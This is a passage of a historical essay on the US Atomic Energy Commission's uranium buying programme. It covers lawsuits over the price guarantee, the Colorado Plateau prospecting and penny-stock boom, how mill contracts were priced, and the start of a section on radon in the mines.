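Between 1948 and 1956, several hundred AEC and Geological Survey geologists searched the West for uranium, first on the Plateau and then in Wyoming, New Mexico and other states. The AEC planned 1.2 million feet of drilling for the year to June 1952. It closed about 700 square miles of public land to private claims while it explored, then reopened the land where it found no ore and leased out the rest for a royalty.

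Albrethsen and McGinley count 49 of these leases, and the Department of Energy counts 48. The department's royalty and production figures are harder to reconcile. It reports $5.9 million in royalties by 1962 and 1.2 million pounds of uranium from the leases, which works out to nearly $5 a pound, more than the base price of the ore. The 6.8 million pounds of vanadium from the same land cannot explain such high royalties, because all of it was worth only about $2.1 million at 31 cents a pound. Either the royalties were lower than the department reports or the leases yielded more uranium.

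Government exploration found only about 1 million tons of ore, while private prospectors and companies found about 80 million. These totals may understate the government's contribution, because the AEC published its results and private drillers could start from them. It is hard to say how much of the 80 million tons they would have found without those results.

From 1951 to the middle of 1958, the AEC worked with the Bureau of Public Roads and state agencies to improve more than 1,200 miles of road in six western states. Better roads helped remote mines in particular, because the haulage allowance stopped at 100 miles. A miner 150 miles from the depot had to pay for the last 50 miles himself, which cost $3 a ton even at the AEC's rate.

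### Whether the promise bound the government

Prospectors, like mill owners, risked spending their money before their only customer changed its mind. Miners sued over the AEC's promise three times in the Court of Claims, the federal court that heard money claims against the government.

The first case was *Radium Mines v. United States* (1957). The company had contracted to buy some mining claims, expecting to sell the ore to the AEC. When the AEC refused the ore, the company could not keep up its payments and lost the claims. Government lawyers argued that in Circular 1 the AEC had only invited miners to make offers, which it could accept or reject. The circular's wording supported this argument, because under the heading "Making an Offer" the AEC had asked sellers to write to a post office box in New York and enclose a ten-pound sample, after which it would send them a contract.

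Judge Madden rejected the argument. The AEC had used the title "Ten Year Guaranteed Minimum Price" and wanted people to find and mine uranium. The government had also restricted private dealings so tightly that nobody could prudently have produced uranium without an assured government market. Madden saw this lack of other buyers as a reason to hold the government to its word. It could hardly pay a miner who had met every condition half the price, or refuse to buy at all.

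Radium Mines still lost, because the AEC had promised to pay for uranium that it determined to be recoverable, and the company's ore contained so much lime that no mill then operating in the area could extract the uranium. Madden said that the AEC could not escape its promise by arbitrarily finding ore unusable, but that this finding was apparently correct.

His ruling left open whether the AEC could withdraw an offer before a miner delivered anything. Scott and Heppenstall thought this might soon matter, because the government was running into oversupply. Ordinarily a person who makes an offer can revoke it until the other side accepts. If delivery counted as acceptance, a miner who had spent years exploring had only prepared to accept. His best hope was promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which a court may enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on if injustice would otherwise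 result. In an influential opinion, Judge Learned Hand had denied that remedy in ordinary commercial bargaining. Scott and Heppenstall argued that the circulars were different, because they stayed open for years and the AEC had addressed them to any number of sellers.

*Gay v. United States* (1966) was a much harder case for the miners. Northwest Uranium Mines started prospecting from the air near Spokane, Washington, in 1955. It found a deposit on the Spokane Indian Reservation and drilled it with help from a $29,160 federal exploration loan. In January 1957 an AEC engineer estimated that the deposit held about 616,000 tons of ore averaging 0.116 percent. That July and October, the company proposed to build a plant to process the ore and sell the product to the AEC. On October 28 Johnson announced that the government no longer wanted to expand production. The AEC never took up the proposal,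 and the company's side sued for $5 million in lost profits.

Circular 5 did not cover ore from Washington State, and Circular 1 covered only much richer ore. The plaintiffs therefore argued that the AEC's circulars, speeches, press releases and purchasing habits together amounted to an offer to buy any uranium that a mill could economically treat. The court accepted that the company had reasonably relied on the AEC's general policy, and even that no reasonable businessman would have gone further without a contract. But it rejected the argument because the company had never mined any ore and its plan left price and processing to negotiation. The judges compared the company to someone who has heard a promise of $5 for crossing the Brooklyn Bridge, and who must at least get to the bridge. They regarded the change of policy as a business risk that uranium speculators accepted.

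Industrial Uranium Company, which mined in Monument Valley on the Navajo reservation, did deliver ore. It began selling to the AEC at Monticello in 1956 and received the full Circular 5 price, including payment for vanadium. In early 1957 the AEC sent the company to a new private mill closer to its mines. At first that mill also paid for vanadium, but the mills stopped doing so after the AEC began removing vanadium from the costs it covered in their contracts.

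The company offered its ore to Monticello again, proposed to build its own mill to recover the vanadium, and asked to deliver some of its ore to another mill that was willing to pay the full price. The AEC rejected all three. The company kept selling without the vanadium payment and later sued for about $639,000.

In *Industrial Uranium Company v. United States* (1967), the government argued that the guarantee applied only to deliveries at Monticello, and only to the first 1,000 tons a year from each seller, the amount a miner could deliver without a written contract. The court answered that the AEC itself had sent the company elsewhere. The 1,000-ton limit would have confined the guarantee to between 3 and 5 percent of the uranium ore mined in the country. Johnson had already written in a mining journal in 1958 that hiding behind the 1,000-ton figure would be "evasion, under a technicality"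 of the AEC's assurances to miners.

The company won payment for the vanadium in all its ore with no more than 6 percent lime. It got nothing for the vanadium in ore with more lime, because the AEC had always bought that ore under separate arrangements. One judge dissented, partly because he did not think a court should stretch a promise to pay for vanadium that nobody wanted.

The majority held that while Circular 5 remained in force unamended, the AEC could regulate the timing of deliveries but could not cut the price or flatly refuse eligible ore. But the AEC had reserved the right to amend the circular. These cases did not settle whether it could have used that right to cut the uranium price partway through the guarantee period, after miners had invested, because it kept the price in place until the guarantee expired in March 1962.

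## The prospecting boom on the Colorado Plateau, 1950 to 1957

The guaranteed prices of 1948 did not start a boom straight away. Prospectors in San Juan County, Utah, filed 292 claims in the first nine months of that year, compared with 94 in the previous four years and five months. But Shumway, in *Uranium Mining on the Colorado Plateau*, describes how quickly the mood soured. The AEC's sampling plant at Monticello opened a week late, on July 19, and broke down two days later, after sampling 60 of the 800 tons of ore that miners had brought in. By the end of September Fendoll Sitton, who owned some of the richest independent deposits on the Plateau, was saying he would sell his equipment and lay off his men. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Statistical Data of the Uranium Industry* (1970), American mills sold the agency 115 tons of oxide in the year to June 1949, one ton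 less than the year before.

Miners thought the prices were too low. Shumway blames a deliberate AEC policy of seeking cheap uranium from the larger deposits and doing little for the owners of small ones. By late 1950 the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States was fighting in Korea, and the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo was running out of ore. Johnson, who had taken over raw materials that year, was also less committed than his predecessor to keeping the domestic industry small and cheap. In January 1951, 150 members of the Uranium Ore Producers Association petitioned the AEC for better terms. The AEC responded in March with the $3.50 ore price and the bonus for new mines.

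### From Mi Vida to Ambrosia Lake

In 1950, before the price rise, a Navajo sheepherder named Paddy Martinez made an important find of uranium ore near Grants, New Mexico, well away from the old carnotite mines. *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium* (1951), a confidential survey by four government geologists, McKelvey, Page and colleagues, listed Grants among several deposits not included in its reserve figures.

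Charles Steen, a young petroleum geologist who had lost his job with an oil company, made the discovery that set off the rush. In March 1951 he visited claims south-east of Moab, Utah, where prospectors had known of small outcrops since 1916 but had never mined them profitably. The rock behind the outcrops formed an anticline, an upward fold, and Steen staked fifteen claims there, where any ore would be deep underground. He could afford only a dilapidated drill. His mother mortgaged her home in Texas to support him, but in July 1952 the bit came off and was left at the bottom of the hole, several feet above the level where he expected ore.

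Steen threw some of the grey rock cores into his jeep and drove to town to tell his wife that they were finished. A friend was testing rocks with a Geiger counter at a service station, and one of Steen's cores sent the needle off the scale. The drill had entered the top of a fourteen-foot layer of very rich ore. Steen reached it by tunnel in February 1953, and by September he had taken out more than a million dollars' worth. He called the mine Mi Vida.

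Vernon Pick found his deposit a month before Steen did. Pick had run a business rewinding electric motors until the shop burned down in 1951. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9*, he went to the AEC's office in Grand Junction, Colorado, and befriended Charles Rasor, one of its geologists, who pointed him to the desert around Hanksville, Utah. Pick searched it for nine months, mostly on foot. On June 2, 1952, sick from bad water and about to give up, he sat down on a boulder beside Muddy Creek and noticed that his radiation detector had jammed at the top of its range. In August 1954 he sold the mine, later known as Hidden Splendor, to Atlas Corporation for $9 million in cash and stock.

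The biggest deposits were found later and contained poorer ore. In 1955 Louis Lothman drilled into uranium at Ambrosia Lake, north of Grants. By the end of 1969 New Mexico's mines had shipped 36.4 million tons of ore, which held 79,410 tons of oxide, more than the mines of Utah and Colorado combined. New Mexico's ore averaged 0.22 percent oxide, compared with 0.32 percent for Utah's. In Wyoming, north of the Plateau, miners were already opening mines in 1954, but Albrethsen and McGinley date the large discoveries there to soon after May 1956.

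### Claims for $1,000, shares for a cent

Shumway divides the prospectors of the early 1950s into old hands, young men who had learned from their fathers, local farmers and shopkeepers who had once laughed at uranium, and strangers. Most were strangers, with Geiger counters and some geological training but no knowledge of the region.

Staking a claim on public land took little money. A prospector piled up stones, left a written notice among them and recorded the claim at the county courthouse. After that he had to do $100 worth of work on the claim each year or lose it. In the lean years before the war, men without cash had relied on grubstakes, in which a backer paid for food and supplies in return for a share of whatever they found. Howard Balsley, a Forest Service employee in Moab, became half owner of some good claims this way.

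During the boom, prospectors could also sell their claims. Any claim with a tiny outcrop of ore fetched at least $1,000. When those became scarce, investors bought ground with no visible ore in promising areas and hoped that drilling would reveal another Mi Vida, ideally with the AEC paying for the drilling. This sometimes worked. Sitton, who had been gloomy in 1948, paid $200,000 for claims that a family of veteran prospectors had staked in San Juan County. He got the AEC to drill them, and the first held several million dollars' worth of uranium.

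Most people who wanted to profit from the boom bought stock instead of prospecting. Early in 1954 a promoter named Jay Walters formed the Uranium Oil and Trading Company in Salt Lake City and offered three million shares at one cent each. Established brokers were reluctant to handle them, so a young agent, Jack Coombs, sold them in a friend's coffee shop and took in $10,000 in the first week. The price rose at least 500 percent within a few weeks. Trading in uranium shares rose from about 200,000 a day in March to 7 million in May. Lisbon Uranium, which had claims near Steen's, opened at 20 cents and reached $2.25 a month later. Standard Uranium sold 1,430,000 shares at $1.25 in one day, raising nearly $1.8 million.

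Few buyers read the prospectus. The shares paid no dividends and most of the companies found little uranium, so prices began to fall by the middle of 1955. By the end of 1956, stocks that had once cost 30 cents were selling for half a cent.

Shumway defends the trade up to a point. He says an unusually large part of the money did go into looking for uranium, and that promoters, not miners, took most of the rest by buying early, spreading rumours and selling at the peak. He gives no totals, so it is hard to know how much went elsewhere. But if he is roughly right, the AEC's guarantee brought in a good deal of exploration money that never appeared in its budget. That money came from coffee-shop investors, most of whom lost their stake.

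Large companies were arriving as the penny stocks faded. The *Seventeenth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1955) notes how many long-established mining firms had entered the business in the previous year or two. Homestake, Anaconda, Phillips Petroleum and Kerr-McGee could pay for deep drilling and mills. Shumway therefore separates the rush, which was over by the end of 1956, from the mining boom, which lasted about another decade.

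### Moab and Grants

Between the 1950 and 1960 censuses, Moab grew from 1,274 people to 4,682, and Grants from 2,251 to 10,274. Car dealers, bars and restaurants followed the miners. Steen, whose family had been living in a tar-paper shack, built a $250,000 house with a swimming pool and servants' quarters, and flew to Salt Lake City every week for rumba lessons. Voters elected him to the Utah legislature in 1958, but the work bored him and he resigned in 1961.

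Moab and Grants survived the bust, which Power Magazine says left abandoned communities. In 2020 Moab had 5,366 people and Grants had 9,163, both fairly close to their 1960 populations, though Moab now depends mainly on tourism.

### Reserves, ore and workers

The AEC's statistics give the growth year by year, in short tons:

| | 1950 | 1953 | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore delivered | 251,100 | 734,204 | 1,524,180 | 3,004,569 | 3,695,320 |
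| Oxide in that ore | 810 | 2,315 | 4,425 | 8,433 | 9,843 |
| Concentrate the AEC bought | 459 | 1,163 | 2,784 | 5,958 | 8,482 |
| Oxide in known reserves at year's end | 3,000 | 15,203 | 67,595 | 164,055 | 210,109 |

Ore deliveries grew almost fifteenfold from 1950 to 1957, but the uranium oxide in them grew only about twelvefold because the average grade fell from 0.32 to 0.27 percent. Open pits' share of the ore rose from 9 to 44 percent over the same period.

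Scott and Heppenstall compare ore reserves of about 2 million tons in 1948 with more than 78 million in early 1958. The earlier figure includes "potential" ore that nobody had yet proved, so the comparison probably understates the growth. By the AEC's count, reserves of uranium oxide grew about 95-fold, from 2,200 tons to 210,109.

By then, more than 8,000 people worked in the mines and mills, compared with 55 miners in 1946. Some of those who worked underground later died of lung cancer. The mines were also producing ore faster than the mills could treat it, and the AEC reported large stockpiles as early as January 1955.

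A few producers were far larger than the rest. Scott and Heppenstall report that 727 shippers delivered ore in the year to June 1957, and that only six of them produced more than 100,000 tons. Those six must have shipped more than 600,000 tons, at least a sixth of a total that was probably around 3.5 million. The other 721 can have averaged no more than about 4,000 tons each. At a grade of 0.20 percent and the base price, 4,000 tons of ore earned $56,000 a year, which made a decent small business, though one far smaller than Mi Vida. The owner paid for labour, powder and machinery out of that sum.

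### Price, geology and luck

The AEC's money may not account for the whole boom, but the contrast between 1949 and the years after March 1951 suggests that it mattered, since the AEC was then paying more for the same rocks. Shumway describes miners going to work after the price rise with an enthusiasm they had not shown even during the war.

Price is a weaker explanation for the later growth in reserves. The AEC left the base price unchanged after March 1951, yet known reserves grew almost 29-fold between the end of 1952 and the end of 1957. The agency estimated reserves at the same Circular 5 prices throughout, so the growth did not come from a looser definition. In 1956 alone the industry added about 105,000 tons of oxide, more than two-fifths of everything found by the end of 1957. A steady price can produce growth like this after a delay, because drilling takes years and people use each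 discovery to decide where to drill next, but only if there is enough ore to find.

In April 1951, just after the price rise, McKelvey and other government geologists judged that prospectors were unlikely to find more than 2,000 tons of uranium a year in ore above 0.1 percent, even under the most favourable conditions. Additions to reserves in 1956 came to about 89,000 tons of uranium, more than forty times that ceiling. If the AEC had believed its advisers, it could reasonably have decided that a high price would mostly enrich the owners of known deposits.

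The same geologists were much better at helping people look for uranium. They had found that the larger carnotite deposits tended to occur where the sandstone was thicker than usual and had changed from reddish brown to a spotted yellowish brown, and where the mudstone beside it had turned greenish grey. They did not fully understand why, but they wrote that these signs had "revolutionized exploration on the Plateau". They had also tested perhaps 15,000 samples, including many from the public, of which about 90 percent held essentially no uranium. Their survey plane could cover a square mile for about $15, but it was unsuitable where the ground rose and fell by more than 700 feet, as it did in much of the canyon country.

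Some of the big discoveries benefited more from this help than others. Private searchers found nearly all the ore, but Pick went where an AEC geologist sent him, and an AEC drill found the ore that made Sitton's fortune. Steen followed his own reading of the rocks, and suppliers turned him away when he asked for drilling parts.

Luck mostly decided who got rich. If Steen's drill bit had broken off a few feet higher, he would have gone home with nothing. Luck probably made less difference to the nation's uranium supply. Steen's deposit extended under the neighbouring claims, in a valley that prospectors had been searching for decades. With so many people drilling for uranium at $3.50 a pound, somebody else would very likely have found it.

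### The boom beside imported uranium

For most of the 1950s the United States got more uranium from abroad than from its own mines. In the table below, the calendar-year figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. The figures for fiscal years, which ended in June, come from the AEC's statistics and one of its quarterly reports (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1958). All figures are in tons of oxide.

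| Year | Domestic | Foreign | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 180 | 2,150 | 8% |
| 1950 | 460 | 2,750 | 14% |
| 1955 | 2,780 | 3,800 | 42% |
| Fiscal 1957 | 7,578 | about 8,600 | 47% |
| Fiscal 1958 | 10,246 | 16,111 | 39% |
| 1960 | 17,640 | 18,000 | 49% |

At first nearly all the foreign uranium came from the Congo. South Africa, which recovered uranium from its gold ores, made its first deliveries in April 1953. *Summary of Semiannual Status Report to the President* (AEC Progress Reports and Statistics Branch, 1954) reports that 10 percent of that year's receipts came from Canada and 58 percent from overseas, which leaves 32 percent for American mines.

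The dip in fiscal 1958 came even though American deliveries rose by a third that year, because Canadian deliveries rose faster. Canada supplied 9,459 tons, almost as much as the United States, and overseas producers supplied another 6,652. By the end of June 1958, Canada had 19 plants able to treat 42,000 tons of ore a day, three times the capacity of the 18 American mills then running. Its output was approaching 15,000 tons of oxide a year. Until May 1958, Canada also had a sole buyer, the government company Eldorado, which bought and resold all the uranium that Canadian mines produced.

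The geologists' other forecast in 1951, that the country would have to import most of its uranium, held up well for the rest of the decade, although they were very wrong about how much ore Americans would find. The AEC was buying from nearly everyone who had uranium to sell. Over the whole programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it bought 146,000 tonnes of uranium at home, 54,200 from Canada and 35,500 from Australia, South Africa and the Congo. The domestic figure looks somewhat high, since the 349 million pounds of oxide in Albrethsen and McGinley's records contain only about 134,000 tonnes of uranium. With either figure, American mines supplied about three-fifths of the total.

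Without the boom, the AEC would have had roughly half as much new uranium in the year to June 1957. It might have made up some of the difference by paying for still more mines in Canada and South Africa, but Congress had a reason to prefer domestic uranium. In 1952 a subcommittee under Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico had put heavy stress on reducing the country's dependence on foreign ore.

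## The mill contracts, 1947 to 1962

Miners could not sell uranium ore without a mill to treat it, and nobody could build a mill without an AEC contract. By March 1958, about 700 ore shippers had 16 mills to send it to, 15 of them private, according to Scott and Heppenstall. The number of private mills peaked at 27 in 1961. The AEC could therefore manage hundreds of mines through about two dozen agreements, most of them negotiated by its Grand Junction office.

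### Who bought the ore

The AEC bought 3.37 million tons of ore, less than a tenth of the about 40 million tons that American mines had produced by March 1962. The agency resold most of its ore to private mills, then bought the uranium back as concentrate. In the spring of 1958, private buying stations took more than 96 percent of the 1.23 million tons that miners delivered. By then the AEC had only two stations open, at Monticello and Grants.

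Private mills differed widely in how much ore they took from outsiders. Albrethsen and McGinley give the sources for most of them over the life of their AEC contracts, which in some cases ran past 1962:

| Mill | Company's own mines | Independent miners | AEC stockpiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybell, Colorado | 95% | 5% | none |
| Gunnison, Colorado | 94% | 6% | none |
| Rifle, Colorado | 62% | 38% | none |
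| Durango, Colorado | 53% | 47% | none |
| Mexican Hat, Utah | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Moab, Utah | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Tuba City, Arizona | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 5% | 95% with AEC ore | included at left |

### From proposal to delivery

The mill at Mexican Hat, on the Navajo reservation in southern Utah, is a good example of the process. The AEC sent Industrial Uranium Company to this mill in 1957. The mill's owner, Texas-Zinc Minerals Corporation, and a predecessor company negotiated with the AEC for almost a year before signing a contract on July 17, 1956.

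A company first submitted a detailed proposal. It had to show that it had the money and technical skill, estimate its costs, and prove that enough ore was within reach in its own mines and those of independent miners nearby. In late 1956, after Texas-Zinc had signed but before its mill opened, the AEC also had Industrial Uranium's ore tested to see whether the planned process could treat it.

The two sides then agreed on the plant's capacity in tons of ore a day. The mill at Mexican Hat opened in November 1957 at 775 tons and expanded to 1,000 the next year.

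They also agreed on a term, usually five years or more, to give the company time to pay off its plant. Albrethsen and McGinley record some much shorter contracts. The first contract for Rifle lasted nine months, and the first for Naturita, Colorado, lasted about two years. Both were old vanadium mills that needed alterations, so their owners had less new money at risk. Texas-Zinc was building a new mill, and its contract ran to March 1962.

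The AEC could not cancel a mill contract on its own. Until May 1958, the mill had to deliver everything it produced, up to the annual maximum the AEC had agreed to buy. The AEC weighed and sampled each lot of concentrate and compared its analysis with the company's before settling the amount due.

Most contracts also obliged the mill to buy from independent miners who offered suitable ore, up to a stated share of its needs. For Texas-Zinc that share was 20 percent at first and 50 percent from August 1958. Dawn Mining, in Washington State, had to keep 25 percent of its 400-ton mill available. Until April 1962 the mill had to pay these miners at least the Circular 5 price for their uranium. (After that date the AEC asked only for "reasonable" ore prices, and used the contracts to enforce quotas for individual mines.)

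The AEC lent Texas-Zinc money to buy ore before the mill opened. In June 1957 the company mortgaged its ore to the AEC as security for up to $1.5 million in advances. The AEC was to recover the advances by withholding part of its payments for concentrate.

Once a mill was running, the company reported every month on the ore it had treated and the uranium it had recovered.

### How the AEC arrived at a price

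Early in the programme the AEC rejected a uniform price for concentrate and instead negotiated a price with each company. It started with the cost of ore, then added haulage, the estimated cost of milling, a sum to write off the plant, and a profit. It also allowed for uranium lost in processing.

Nobody published a full breakdown of any mill's price, but some of the pieces for Mexican Hat are available. Its ore averaged 0.28 percent, or 5.6 pounds of oxide a ton. Under the revised Circular 5, that ton cost the mill:

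- 5.6 pounds at the base price of $3.50: $19.60
- a premium of 75 cents on the 1.6 pounds above the fourth: $1.20
- the development allowance of 50 cents a pound: $2.80

The total is $23.60. Much of the ore came from the White Canyon district, about 70 miles away, which adds $4.20 for haulage at 6 cents a mile. The mill recovered 93 percent of the uranium, so a ton of ore yielded about 5.21 pounds for sale. Texas-Zinc received an average of $9.02 a pound under its contract, or $46.98 for each ton it treated. That leaves $19.18 a ton for milling, plant and profit. The split of that sum below is invented:

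| | Per ton of ore | Per pound of concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Ore at Circular 5 prices | $23.60 | $4.53 |
| Haulage | $4.20 | $0.81 |
| Milling (illustrative) | $10.00 | $1.92 |
| Writing off the plant (illustrative) | $5.00 | $0.96 |
| Profit (illustrative) | $4.18 | $0.80 |
| **Total** | **$46.98** | **$9.02** |

The $9.02 includes some deliveries at the flat $8 a pound that replaced negotiated prices in April 1962, so the negotiated price must have been a little higher.

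The cost listed for ore includes processing losses. A pound of oxide in the ore cost $4.21, but the mill had to buy about 1.08 pounds to sell one, which raised the ore cost to $4.53 per pound sold.

The AEC got cheaper uranium by committing to a longer contract, which lowered the write-off on each ton of ore. By March 1962, $5 a ton would have repaid a plant costing just under $7 million, at the mill's average rate of 850 tons a day. If the AEC had promised to buy for only two years, the company would have needed about $11 a ton to recover the same sum, which would have raised the price by $1.16 a pound.

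A price based on costs can encourage waste, because a company that spends more is paid more. The AEC avoided some of this by fixing the price in advance from estimates. A company that then cut its costs or recovered more uranium kept the extra profit, according to the *Ninth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1951). In the example, raising recovery from 93 to 96 percent would bring in another $1.52 a ton and increase the mill's profit by more than a third.

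The company kept such gains only until the next negotiation. In August 1958 the AEC restudied the costs at Mexican Hat and cut the base price from $8.15 a pound to $7.95. (Average payments were higher than either figure, so the AEC evidently paid for some items separately, probably including haulage.) The 20-cent cut matched the allowance for vanadium in independent miners' ore, which the AEC had decided to stop covering. The AEC had wanted to cut another 2.5 cents for the vanadium royalty that Texas-Zinc owed the Navajo Tribe, but it relented when the company objected.

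Durango's price fell much further. The AEC paid Vanadium Corporation of America an average of $11.27 a pound there under the first contract and $8.02 under the next, which began in July 1958. By then the mill had been running for nine years, so much of the fall may have come from the AEC no longer paying for a plant the company had already written off. The AEC waited until the first contract ran out to get that cut, though as sole buyer it could have tried to force it much earlier.

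### Vanadium and the mill at Monticello

The older mills could not produce uranium without also producing vanadium. Durango's ore held more than five pounds of vanadium oxide for every pound of uranium oxide. If steelmakers had stopped buying vanadium, the mill's owner would have had reason to treat less ore, and the AEC would have received less uranium.

The AEC therefore guaranteed to buy, within limits, vanadium that these mills could not sell elsewhere, at $0.98475 a pound. Between 1949 and 1959 it took 28.6 million pounds from six mills, including its own, for about $28 million. Union Carbide's mills at Rifle and Uravan supplied almost half. Most of the vanadium went into the government's strategic stockpile. The government eventually sold all of it by competitive bidding for somewhat more than it had paid, so the guarantee seems to have cost little apart from storage and interest.

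Monticello itself began as a wartime vanadium mill. The AEC acquired it in July 1948 and spent $1.19 million rebuilding it. The Galigher Company ran it from 1949, and National Lead took over in April 1956. As the government owned both the ore and the plant, the AEC paid these firms their costs and a fixed fee instead of a price per pound. The mill closed in January 1960 after producing 4.6 million pounds of oxide, a little over 1 percent of everything the AEC bought from domestic mills. (The AEC had also bought the Durango plant in 1948, but it leased it to Vanadium Corporation of America, which later exercised an option to buy.)

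Monticello was useful to the AEC beyond the uranium it produced. It treated difficult ores that no private mill within reach could process, and it gave the AEC its own figures on milling costs to use in negotiations. It also let the agency test new processes at full scale. In 1955 it became the first mill to use resin-in-pulp, a method developed at the AEC's pilot plant in Grand Junction. In this process, resin beads collect dissolved uranium from the muddy liquid left after leaching. Private mills at Tuba City and Moab opened with the same process the following year.

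### What the AEC bought and what it paid

The AEC's yearly purchases from domestic mills, with fiscal years ending in June, were as follows:

| Fiscal year | Tons of U3O8 | Average price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 116 | $7.14 |
| 1953 | 968 | $12.35 |
| 1957 | 7,505 | $10.49 |
| 1961 | 17,646 | $8.50 |
| 1962 | 17,244 | $8.15 |
| 1966 | 10,178 | $8.00 |
| 1971 (to December 1970) | 1,295 | $5.54 |

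The programme bought a total of 348.8 million pounds for $2.98 billion. About 1.5 million of those pounds came from phosphate plants and other minor sources, at an average of $14.25 a pound. By June 1962 the mills had delivered 54 percent of their eventual total, at an average of $9.18 a pound.

The average price rose by almost three-quarters between 1948 and 1953, partly because the AEC raised its ore prices in 1949 and 1951. It then fell by $3.85 a pound between 1953 and 1961. Ore prices cannot explain this fall, because the AEC did not change them from March 1951 until the guarantee ended. Some of the fall came from mills recovering more of the uranium in their ore. For ore like Mexican Hat's, raising recovery from Durango's 80 percent to 93 percent would save 74 cents a pound, so most of the reduction must have come from haulage, milling, plant, vanadium and profit.

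Larger mills helped lower the price of uranium. The pilot-scale mill at Hite, Utah, treated about 20 tons of ore a day from 1949 to 1953, recovered 57 percent of the uranium and received $13.93 a pound. Kermac's mill at Ambrosia Lake, which opened in 1958, treated about 3,000 tons a day, recovered 97 percent and received an average of $7.49 a pound, although that average includes the low prices of the programme's last two years.

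### How much control the contracts gave

Indall (2006), in *A Historical Review of the Relationship between the Federal Government and the Domestic Uranium Industry*, describes the government as "basically establishing all operational criteria and the concentrate price". Indall was general counsel to the uranium producers' association, which had an interest in stressing the government's responsibility for the industry. He is nearly right about the price but overstates the government's control over operations.

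The AEC had strong but incomplete control over quantity. It decided which mills could exist and how much it would buy from each, and it sometimes refused a mill's request to produce more. But the nominal capacities did not strictly limit how much ore the mills treated. Gunnison had a nominal capacity of 200 tons a day but averaged about 350, because its ore was poorer than expected and it had to treat more of it. Maybell had a nominal capacity of 300 tons a day and averaged 700.

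The AEC had nearly complete control over where the uranium went. Even after it stopped requiring mills to sell it their whole output, they needed the AEC's written permission to sell to anyone else before April 1962.

The AEC controlled the price of ore as well as concentrate. The companies knew their own costs better than the AEC did, though the Monticello mill narrowed the gap. The AEC watched refineries, the next stage after the mills, more closely. It reported that it usually reset refinery prices every quarter and had the right to inspect the refineries' books. It described no such routine for the mills, whose prices could stay the same for years.

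The AEC learned a great deal from the monthly reports, but it still did not know exactly what was happening to the uranium. At Durango, 809,253 pounds of uranium oxide, about 8 percent of what went into the mill, could not be accounted for in the product, the waste or the stocks. At Naturita, the unexplained loss was nearly 11 percent. Bad sampling could explain these discrepancies as easily as real losses could.

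Working conditions are the clearest gap in the mill contracts. The AEC generally put a health and safety clause into contracts that reimbursed a company's costs, so it knew how to write one. Albrethsen and McGinley describe the mill contracts' terms at length and mention nothing similar. The AEC's contracts gave it even less control over conditions for independent miners, who usually sold to the mill and had no contract with the AEC.

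### Safe profits and power over small miners

One objection to this system is that it guaranteed a few large companies a profit and put small miners at their mercy. Five groups (Atlas, Union Carbide, Kerr-McGee, Anaconda and the two Homestake partnerships) did sell the AEC about 65 percent of its domestic concentrate, counting each mill under its last owner during the programme. This method somewhat overstates the concentration before 1962, because Atlas bought both of its mills in 1962 and 1963.

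Companies with their own mines had an advantage. When the AEC priced concentrate, it valued a company's own ore at Circular 5 prices, whatever the ore had cost to mine. If Texas-Zinc had mined a ton for $15, the AEC would still have valued it at $23.60. The extra $8.60 would have been twice the mill's profit in the worked example. The rule did not favour large firms as such, because an independent miner with equally good ore would have made the same extra money, but large firms owned many of the best deposits.

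The AEC guaranteed a sale and a price, but the company bore the risk that its costs would be higher than expected. The grade of Gunnison's ore averaged 0.24 percent in 1958 and had dropped to between 0.10 and 0.14 percent by 1960. The mill there closed after little more than four years, and the one at Lakeview, Oregon, closed after less than two.

Monticello offers a rough check on whether the AEC was overpaying. Under Galigher its concentrate cost the government $11.16 a pound, compared with an average of $11.66 from all domestic mills in fiscal years 1950 to 1956. Under National Lead the cost was $9.36, compared with $9.27 from all mills in fiscal 1957 to 1960. If private owners had been making enormous profits on milling, the government's own mill should have been much cheaper. But it may have been inefficient, since it was small, treated difficult ores and recovered only 83 percent of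 the uranium. The comparison also doesn't measure profits on mining, because the AEC paid roughly the same Circular 5 prices for Monticello's ore. Audited accounts for a few private mills and their mines would be much better evidence.

The complaint about small miners is more convincing. A mill with no rival nearby was the only buyer in its district. The price floor prevented it from lowering the price per ton by buying less ore, but it could still turn ore away. It alone decided whether a miner's ore suited its process, and once it had bought its required share from independents, it could refuse the rest. In February 1957 Texas-Zinc told Industrial Uranium that it could not take large tonnages of ore below 0.20 percent, although Circular 5 set prices for ore down to 0.10 percent. Texas-Zinc also reserved the right to change the maximum it would accept.

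Most mills in the table took far more independent ore than a 20 or 25 percent rule would have required. They had reason to, because a mill with spare capacity earned its milling margin on every extra pound, whoever had dug the ore, as long as the AEC would buy the concentrate. Independent miners around Moab or Tuba City therefore had a willing customer, but those around Gunnison or Maybell were in a weaker position because the local mill could run near capacity on ore from its own mines.

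The AEC did much to create these local monopolies. It closed its own buying station when a mill opened, and it could refuse to let anyone build a second mill, as it did when Industrial Uranium proposed one in 1958. It considered the independents as a group when it set the share of ore a mill had to buy from them, but they had no representative in the negotiations.

In 1957 Northwest Uranium Mines, the Spokane company that later sued for lost profits, asked both Dawn and Vitro, which ran the Salt Lake City mill, to buy its ore or a partly processed slurry. Neither would pay a price Northwest could accept. Dawn would have had to alter its plant, and Vitro might have been interested if the AEC had changed Vitro's contract. Northwest therefore had to go back to the AEC.

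## Radon in the mines and who was responsible for it, 1949 to 1971

In *Begay v. United States* (1984), a suit by Navajo miners, Judge Copple found that the AEC's mill contracts contained broadly worded "health and safety" stipulations, as a 1936 law on government suppliers required. Albrethsen and McGinley mention no such terms. Nobody used the 1936 law to limit radon, a radioactive gas in the mines, until 1967. By then miners were already dying of lung cancer, and hundreds more died later.

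The danger was mainly underground, because radon disperses in open air. The Federal Radiation Council advised the President on radiation. Its 1967 staff report, *Guidance for the Control of Radiation Hazards in Uranium Mining*, reports 916 men in underground uranium mines in 1954 and 4,908 in 1960.

### How radon harms the lung

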